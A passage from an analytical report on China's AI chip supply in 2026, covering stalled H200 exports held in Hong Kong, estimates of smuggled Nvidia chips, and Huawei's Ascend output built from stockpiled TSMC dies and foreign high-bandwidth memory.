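| January | Beijing's conditional clearance for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Over 400,000 |
| May | US approval for ten companies, at up to 100,000 each | Up to 1,000,000 |
| July | Total that Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve | Under 200,000 |
| November | Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
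| November | Chips in mainland China, by Grunewald's estimate | About 40,000 |

In the first half of the year both governments caused delays. China stopped H200s at customs in January, then gave conditional clearance two weeks later, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, according to IFP. It announced a restart later that month. Washington was meanwhile considering a cap of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, PC Gamer reported. Its approval of ten companies became public only in May. As late as July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong together, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200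 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

From then on, Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August. The US had cleared them for up to ten times as many, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A few other companies later got about 10,000 each, which fits Grunewald's total of 40,000.

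Hong Kong was one of very few places to store the chips that met both governments' conditions. Beijing wanted them off the mainland, while BIS offered its easier review only for China and Macau. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, but US export law has treated it as part of China since 2020. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report.

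Engineers on the mainland could use those chips over the internet, but Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them all. An H200 draws about 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts, or about 840 with cooling and other equipment. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* puts the total capacity of Hong Kong's data centres at about 581 megawatts, and other customers presumably already use most of that.

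If Beijing had admitted the chips in Hong Kong, the mainland would have about 640,000 H200s, well above Grunewald's forecast. Washington's slow licensing therefore delayed Chinese buyers by several months, but Beijing caused most of the shortfall by November. Buyers still wanted the chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland in late October, three times as much as a year earlier, and buyers were also getting small numbers through intermediaries.

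This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 600,000, which comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $34,000 each, that many chips would be worth about $20 billion, more than eight times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may still own most of them and not have recorded a sale, which would fit an August estimate in the Financial Times that the company was holding 500,000 H200s made mainly for China. If the true number in Hong Kong is much lower, Washington or Nvidia itself may be responsible for more of the shortfall. But even 100,000 chips there would be more than twice as many as Beijing had let in.

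The Chinese debate over the H200 helps explain Beijing's reluctance. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found that many people in that debate feared becoming dependent again on a product that Washington could cut off at will. The fear was reasonable, since Washington had already halted sales of the H20 once. Keeping Nvidia out also guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of the Chinese market for high-end AI chips that year.

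On 17 November, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. It gave no reason. The halt may matter little for now if hundreds of thousands of chips are still being held in Hong Kong.

Chinese companies have already moved on to a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow without special permission. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is twice as many as all the H20s that China bought, and if the pattern holds, BIS will restrict these cards next. However, large orders can go undelivered, as happened with H20s in 2025.

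### How a stockpile ages

Chips can fail, but their owners more often retire them because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. IFP estimates that a chip is used to train the most advanced models for about four years. On that estimate, the H800s will no longer be used for this training at some point during 2027, and the newest H20s in 2029. Both can keep running finished models after that.

Electricity is the main reason older chips cost more to run than newer ones for the same work. According to Epoch AI, an A100, released in 2020, performs about 780 billion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1,400 billion for an H100 and 2,250 billion for a B200. Matching one B200 at full speed takes about seven A100s, which together use 2.9 times as much power.

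Saving electricity is a weak reason to retire an old chip in China. Seven A100s do about as much work as one B200 but draw about 1.9 kilowatts more, or 3.8 if the rest of the data centre doubles the figure. At the higher figure, the A100s use an extra 33,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about 20,000 yuan at an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in October, or about 2.5 million yuan per chip if the server holds eight. The annual saving on electricity would be less than 1% of the chip's price. An American company will retire its A100s much sooner, because it can buy the new chip for far less and, if it is short of power, the swap lets the same site do nearly three times as much work.

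Scarcity can also raise the price of older chips, which normally lose value as better ones come out. The price of an H200 server in China tripled in a year. Prices vary a lot between sellers. In October a Chinese university's tender listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), while the server price works out at 750,000 yuan per chip.

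Failures are harder to estimate because they depend on heat, workload and maintenance. If 5% of a fleet's chips fail each year and the owner cannot buy replacements, 81% still work after four years (0.95⁴). Most servers hold eight chips, so if failures strike at random, only 19% of servers will still have all eight working (0.81⁸). By moving working chips from some broken servers into others, the owner can raise the share of complete servers to about 81% of the original fleet. Power supplies, fans and network cards can be reused in the same way. A large owner with good technicians can therefore keep an old fleet running for years, while a small company with three or four servers may lose most of its capacity to a few faults.

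The table applies the 5% rate to all 463,000 H100-equivalents that China had bought legally by spring 2026. It assumes that the world's stock of computing power only doubles each year, rather than growing 3.3-fold annually as it has since 2022, and that China adds no more legally bought chips.

| Years from spring 2026 | Still working (H100-equivalents) | World stock | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
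| 0 | 463,000 | 20 million | 2.3% |
| 1 | 440,000 | 40 million | 1.1% |
| 2 | 418,000 | 80 million | 0.5% |
| 3 | 397,000 | 160 million | 0.25% |
| 4 | 377,000 | 320 million | 0.12% |

The fleet loses less than a fifth of its computing power but about 95% of its share of the world total. The share falls mainly because everyone else's fleets grow, and the failure rate has little effect on it. If 2% of the chips failed each year, 427,000 H100-equivalents would remain after four years, compared with 317,000 if 9% failed, but the share would be between 0.10% and 0.13% in both cases.

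How much an aging stockpile limits a company depends on what the company uses it for. Serving a fixed number of users with a model of a fixed size takes about the same amount of computing power every year, and better software may let the company serve more people on the same chips. But a company trying to match the largest American training runs falls further behind each year as those runs grow, even if none of its chips break.

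## How many smuggled chips have reached China

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, based on court cases and what sellers in China told reporters. Cruder but more recent estimates, based on gaps in customs statistics and supply-chain data, suggest that the total may since have passed one million.

### Documented cases

Epoch AI began with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 described in indictments or press investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (the rows below are rounded).

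| Case | H100-equivalents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | One guilty plea; co-founder awaiting trial |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | US investigation; company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Eight smaller cases | About 17,000 | Indictments and press reports |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the total. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October. Liaw denies the charges, and the court moved his trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling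 Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't settle how many chips reached China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers got there, in April and May 2025. That would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the average value in the case. Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. Grunewald argues that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, when all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred. Most of the servers therefore probably went elsewhere, though not necessarily all to China.

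Two more reports have come out since Epoch AI compiled its list. In one of them, The Information reported that Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Its sources were two people who know a former Megaspeed executive. Epoch AI may have already counted some of these chips, but if even half are additional, the documented total rises by about three quarters.

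The other report concerns far fewer chips but places them inside China. Bloomberg obtained financing documents stating that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, agreed in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The rent was 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Bloomberg put that at roughly four and a half times the going rate in the United States.

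Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US licence. Nvidia and Supermicro said they do not do business with the firms involved.

The servers probably exist, whoever the tenant is, because a Beijing bank accepted them as part of the security for a 200 million yuan loan. The owner could pledge them openly because China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the US restricts. If each server holds eight chips, the deal covers 256 B300s, or about 640 H100-equivalents, which is 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The White House had already made a broader accusation in July. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, said Moonshot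 had acquired servers with GB300s, another Blackwell product, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios did not say in the statement how many servers there were.

### Allowing for undetected smuggling

Epoch AI lowered the total from its list of cases because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total because investigators and journalists probably miss most smuggling.

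A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each of Epoch AI's ranges. If three quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, the list shrinks from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 190,000. A 20% discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this part of the study. The table changes one assumption at a time in the rough version:

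| Assumption | Epoch AI's range | Resulting total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 10% to 80% | 1.5 million to 190,000 |
| Megaspeed chips that reached China | 0 to 50,000 | 430,000 to 780,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports | 61% to 94% | 460,000 to 710,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China | $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion | 490,000 to 720,000 |

Uncertainty about the detection rate alone produces almost all of Epoch AI's range for this method, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI chose a median of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It argued that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

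There is no direct evidence that 25% is right for chips. But the Supermicro indictment alone doubled the list, so if the allegations are broadly true, less than half of the smuggling was public knowledge before March 2026. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers brought in more than 300,000 H100-equivalents. That seems slightly too confident, since its own discounts cut the documented cases to about half that number.

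As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number of smuggled chips from the number of sellers and how many chips each handled, using a method adapted from CNAS. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers of restricted chips in China and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the 2024 total to about 144,000.

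A few very large dealers could push the number of smuggled chips much higher. One reportedly sold nearly $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20. Epoch AI's estimate based on sellers allows for dealers of that size. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close for estimates this uncertain. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from the two distributions. The combined median is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of 615,000 even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the documented cases. Epoch AI explains that averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median and narrows the range. The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either method. A slightly lower median and a wider range would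 be easier to defend, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about detection.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of 159,000 H100s reached China in 2024, and the equivalent of 480,000 H100s in 2025. Their total computing power tripled, while the number of chips rose by two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase came from the switch to more powerful Blackwell chips.

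### Customs records

Exporting and importing countries both record trade, so their figures for the same goods should roughly match. In another Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared these figures for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

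The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average value in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 each. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Adding the two figures together could count some servers twice.

Such figures might differ for several innocent reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters do not, but this typically adds only a few per cent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but this matters little over a two-year period.

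A more serious problem is that the two countries may be recording different things. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it is sending them. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a trader in Singapore, who resells them to China, Malaysia reports an export to Singapore and China reports an import from Malaysia. This trade can be legal, since many servers contain no restricted chips, and until April 2025 Chinese companies could lawfully import servers with H20s. The main customs heading for computers is also broad, covering everything from cheap laptops to AI servers, as Tom's Hardware notes. Legal trade through third countries could therefore explain a substantial part of the $3.2 billion.

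Differences in how countries record trade can also hide smuggling. If smugglers take a server made in Taiwan through Malaysia, China may record it as Taiwanese, so it does not appear in the Malaysian gap. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Legal servers that travel through a third country produce the same mismatch, so their description of the public statistics as "infallible" is too strong.

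Their evidence on prices is more convincing. The goods they trace through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Eight chips at the average price in the Supermicro case would cost about $250,000, so the higher average fits servers with the newest chips, perhaps at a mark-up. But the average jumped only in 2026, so it is weak evidence about the gap in 2024 and 2025.

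Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026. If all of it were AI servers at the Supermicro price, it would amount to about 620,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. The true number is probably lower, since the category includes ordinary servers and perhaps some licensed H200s.

Authorities have intercepted very little by comparison. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced US AI chips since July 2025. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million (S$16.7 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). A later seizure was worth $12.2 million, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two seizures equal 1% of the value in the Supermicro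 case.

Searching trade records for individual shipments doesn't find much more. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At the Supermicro price, that is fewer than 800 H100-equivalents.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis has consistently found that more chips leave factories than arrive in known data centres outside China. It concludes from this gap and private sources that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure, first published in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), excludes chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Only subscribers can see the detailed data.

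The table converts this figure to H100-equivalents by assuming that an H100 or H200 draws 700 watts and counts as one, a B200 draws 1,000 watts and counts as 2.5, and a whole data centre draws twice as much power as its chips.

| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | All H100s or H200s | Half of them B200s | All B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million | 3.1 million | 3.8 million |
| Whole data centres | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 1.9 million |

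Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the power figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies about one kilowatt per chip. If all of them were B200s and none of the power went to cooling, they would amount to 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

If the figure covers whole data centres, the two estimates are easier to reconcile. The results for H100s and for an even mix, 1.1 and 1.5 million, are near the top of Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's estimate also only runs to the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at that year's pace, its central estimate would have reached about 1.1 million by mid-November 2026. Replacing that pace with the $11 billion from customs data for 2026 gives about 1.3 million.

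A total of 1.1 to 1.5 million is therefore plausible, but it could be much too high if SemiAnalysis counted the licensed H200s in Hong Kong as chips that ended up in China. With cooling, the reported 600,000 chips there would need about 840 megawatts, more than half of the 1.5 gigawatts. Removing them would leave roughly 470,000 smuggled H100-equivalents if the rest were H100s, or 680,000 if they were an even mix. That range is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. Chips in warehouses elsewhere could inflate the figure in the same way, because they have left the factory but are not in any data centre.

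### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had not publicly acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

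Huang said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Senators of both parties were unconvinced. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board, and that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

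The admission hardly changes the estimates, since every researcher who has tried to count smuggled chips already assumed that there were many. Nvidia could do more to narrow the range by auditing the chips of its other large customers in Southeast Asia, as it did Megaspeed's, and publishing the results. This would directly test the assumption about undetected smuggling.

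## Chinese-made chips and their stockpiled foreign parts

Chinese chipmakers, mostly Huawei, supply about a third of the computing power in Zakaria's count. But Huawei built its 2024 and 2025 chips almost entirely with South Korean memory, and it had obtained enough dies from TSMC in Taiwan to make all of them. It is using up the last of these foreign parts in 2026, so its output now depends on how quickly Chinese factories can replace them. Memory is proving much harder to replace than dies.

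### The parts of an Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for a total of 128 gigabytes. A packaging company mounts the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. Epoch AI assumes in its September 2026 study of Huawei that one package in five fails, wasting two good dies and eight good stacks each time. The older 910B has one die and four stacks.

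The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei acquired the dies and the memory in different ways.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In autumn 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's 910B chip, four years after the US stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to The Japan Times (2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and by April 2025 it faced a possible US penalty of $1 billion or more, which would be unusually large. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) compares it with the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion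 worth of disk drives to Huawei.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. The researcher Lennart Heim estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested.

The value of the order gives a rough check on the figure of 2.9 million dies. Epoch AI puts the order at about $500 million, which would buy 50,000 wafers at an assumed $10,000 each. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, making 4 million in total. About 72% of them would have to work to give 2.9 million, which is reasonable for TSMC's mature 7-nanometre process. The check isn't fully independent, because SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel had quoted the same $500 million. He said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that the amount was unconfirmed.

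The TSMC dies could have supplied Huawei's entire production for two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, the chips contained about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million counting those lost in packaging. SMIC made some of the dies, so Huawei could save part of its TSMC stock. In September 2025, they expected that stock to run out within nine months.

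### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Before 2025, foundries relied largely on their customers' word about how powerful a chip would be. BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025 to change that. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule applies to all logic chips made with 16-nanometre technology or better. The foundry must presume that such a chip is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company attests that it isn't.

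Designers with headquarters in China cannot gain trusted status. They have to send their chips to an approved packaging company outside China, which checks them against a limit of roughly 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the memory and the date of export. A transistor limit is harder to evade than a performance limit because the foundry knows how large and dense a die is, even if the customer lies about its purpose.

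The presumption only helps if the foundry then needs a licence to ship the chip. Whether it does became doubtful after the second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, which had required licences worldwide. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released on 23 July, Senator Warren argued that this had reopened the route Huawei had used, and that BIS had ignored the problem in two rounds of guidance. Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to clarify the rule and to disclose whether it had found any diverted chips. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) considered the rule still in effect.

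The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the problem in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November 2026 that also restricts remote access. The rule leaves designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects foundries and packaging companies whose customers lack trusted status.

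Huawei may have kept some access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that shell companies were still ordering network switches from TSMC for Huawei's AI systems. They also thought TSMC had made Huawei's data centre processor, the Kunpeng 930, with 5-nanometre technology that SMIC cannot match. Neither product is an AI chip, but every wafer TSMC makes for Huawei frees SMIC capacity for Ascend dies.

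### The memory stockpile

Huawei's stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came largely from ordinary sales to other Chinese companies. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. But until December 2024 no rule barred them from selling HBM to most other companies in China, and Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's customers passed it on to Huawei.

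China acquired an estimated 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced the control, and 31 December, when companies had to comply fully. That is enough memory for 875,000 Huawei 910Cs, and more than Huawei needed for all its chips in 2025.

Some HBM also arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with non-working chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove it. Because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, they thought this trade had stopped by September 2025. Epoch AI still includes smuggled memory in its estimates for 2025 and 2026, based on unexplained jumps in the same two companies' revenue, and calls the result highly speculative.

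### Which stock runs out first

Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks, so the two stocks translate into finished chips as follows:

| Stock | Size | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs if 20% of packages fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| Foreign HBM, if Huawei got all of it | 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |
| Foreign HBM, if Huawei got 80% | 10.4 million | 1.30 million | 1.04 million |

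Patel and colleagues' own figure of 1.6 million chips from the HBM assumes no losses. Making some 910Bs instead does not change which stock runs out first, because a 910B also uses four stacks of HBM per die. The dies run out slightly earlier if Huawei got all the memory, but the memory runs out first if other Chinese chipmakers got a fifth of it, as Epoch AI assumes. Memory is the limit in either case, because SMIC can make new dies in large numbers, whereas Chinese companies had hardly begun to make HBM when the stockpiling ended.

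Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei still had some left. Epoch AI starts with Huawei's 10.4 million stacks and subtracts what went into about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million with packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stock in 2025, for a total of 430,000.

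This remainder is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If Huawei's 10.4 million stacks had to supply all the chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025, Huawei could make only about 60,000 more 910Cs before adding smuggled memory. If Huawei got 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, Epoch AI's method gives 410,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock during 2026.

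### SMIC's dies

Without EUV machines, SMIC has a low yield (the share of dies that work), especially for large dies. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, but only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect density.

This probably explains the design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip for 2026. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for the 910C. The table applies the defect rate in Epoch AI's example to both:

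| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area in square millimetres | 665 | 400 |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |

A 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, while a 910C has nearly four fifths. But a wafer used for the 950 yields more than three times as many working dies as one used for the 910C, so it provides more than twice as much computing power in total.

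Even at these low yields, SMIC seems to have enough capacity. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. At the yields in the table, and with a fifth of packages failing, SMIC would need about 11,000 wafers a month to make all the dies for these chips, or 18% of its capacity. SMIC has other customers, including Cambricon and Huawei's phone business, but Huawei could free up capacity by making fewer phone chips. Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

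SMIC's newest process, N+3, has about the same transistor density as N6, a refined version of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology. SemiAnalysis confirmed this by taking a chip apart, but found that SMIC reaches that density with a more complex process, lower efficiency and poorer control. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. SMIC can make enough dies to keep Huawei supplied, but they are considerably weaker than Nvidia's.

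### Chinese memory

CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM on a large scale. To turn that DRAM into HBM, the company has to etch tiny vertical channels through the memory dies, fill them with metal and bond the dies into a stack. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

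Even a sixfold increase adds little in 2026, because most of the new capacity becomes available late in the year and turning a new wafer into a finished AI chip takes about five months. Epoch AI says these delays cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters. It also assumes that a quarter of CXMT's HBM goes to other chipmakers. With a small contribution from another Chinese memory maker, XMC, that leaves Huawei enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips.

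Patel and colleagues had predicted almost the same for CXMT, about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But they concluded that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that its output would fall. Epoch AI now expects Huawei's output to nearly double, mainly because the company designed a chip that does not need HBM.

Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use its own memory, but Epoch AI thinks CXMT may well manufacture the memory in the first version of the chip, the 950PR. Epoch AI also thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type common in phones. The 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's whole prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory, so slow memory slows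 it down less than it slows the next stage, in which the model writes the answer. Huawei intends the 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, for that second stage. It has the same dies as the 950PR but uses HBM and reads 4 terabytes a second.

The stockpiled Samsung memory isn't suitable for the 950DT. The smaller version of the chip needs four stacks of 24 gigabytes each, and most of the stockpiled stacks hold only 16 and are too slow. Huawei can still use them in the older 910C, which is probably why it still makes that chip alongside the new one.

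### Foreign tools and parts

SMIC and CXMT have also stockpiled chipmaking machines. The US usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment controls and expects their governments to introduce similar ones. Patel and colleagues say those governments often do so six months later or never, and Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of machines. CXMT did this in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it, which had not happened by September 2025. Patel and colleagues also reported that ASML could still sell some SMIC plants its NXT:1980 lithography scanner, which can make 7-nanometre chips at high cost.

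Stockpiled machines last longer than stockpiled memory because they can make chips for years, but they need replacement parts and a steady supply of chemicals. SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT still received large volumes of materials that only one foreign supplier makes. Cutting off these materials could slow factories that already have all the machines they need, but the US would need other countries' help to do it. Patel and colleagues give the example of VAT Group in Switzerland, which supplies critical vacuum equipment to toolmakers and could sell to China without violating any Swiss export control.

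### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship. The table groups these chips by the source of their memory. It counts each 950 as 0.51 H100-equivalents and each 910C as 0.79, which reproduces Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
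| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, extended by smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory thus still account for about 43% of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. If a 910B has half the power of a 910C, Huawei's 2025 output was about 575,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips it produces will rise by almost 90% in 2026, but their combined computing power will rise by only about half, because the typical new chip is weaker than a 910C.

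Figures for the other makers are more complete for 2025 than for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* lists shipments by company and cites a TrendForce forecast that shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips will grow by more than 83% in 2026. The right-hand column applies 83% growth to every company, so it is only a rough guide to each one.

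| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | 2026 at 83% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 1,490,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 480,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 210,000 |
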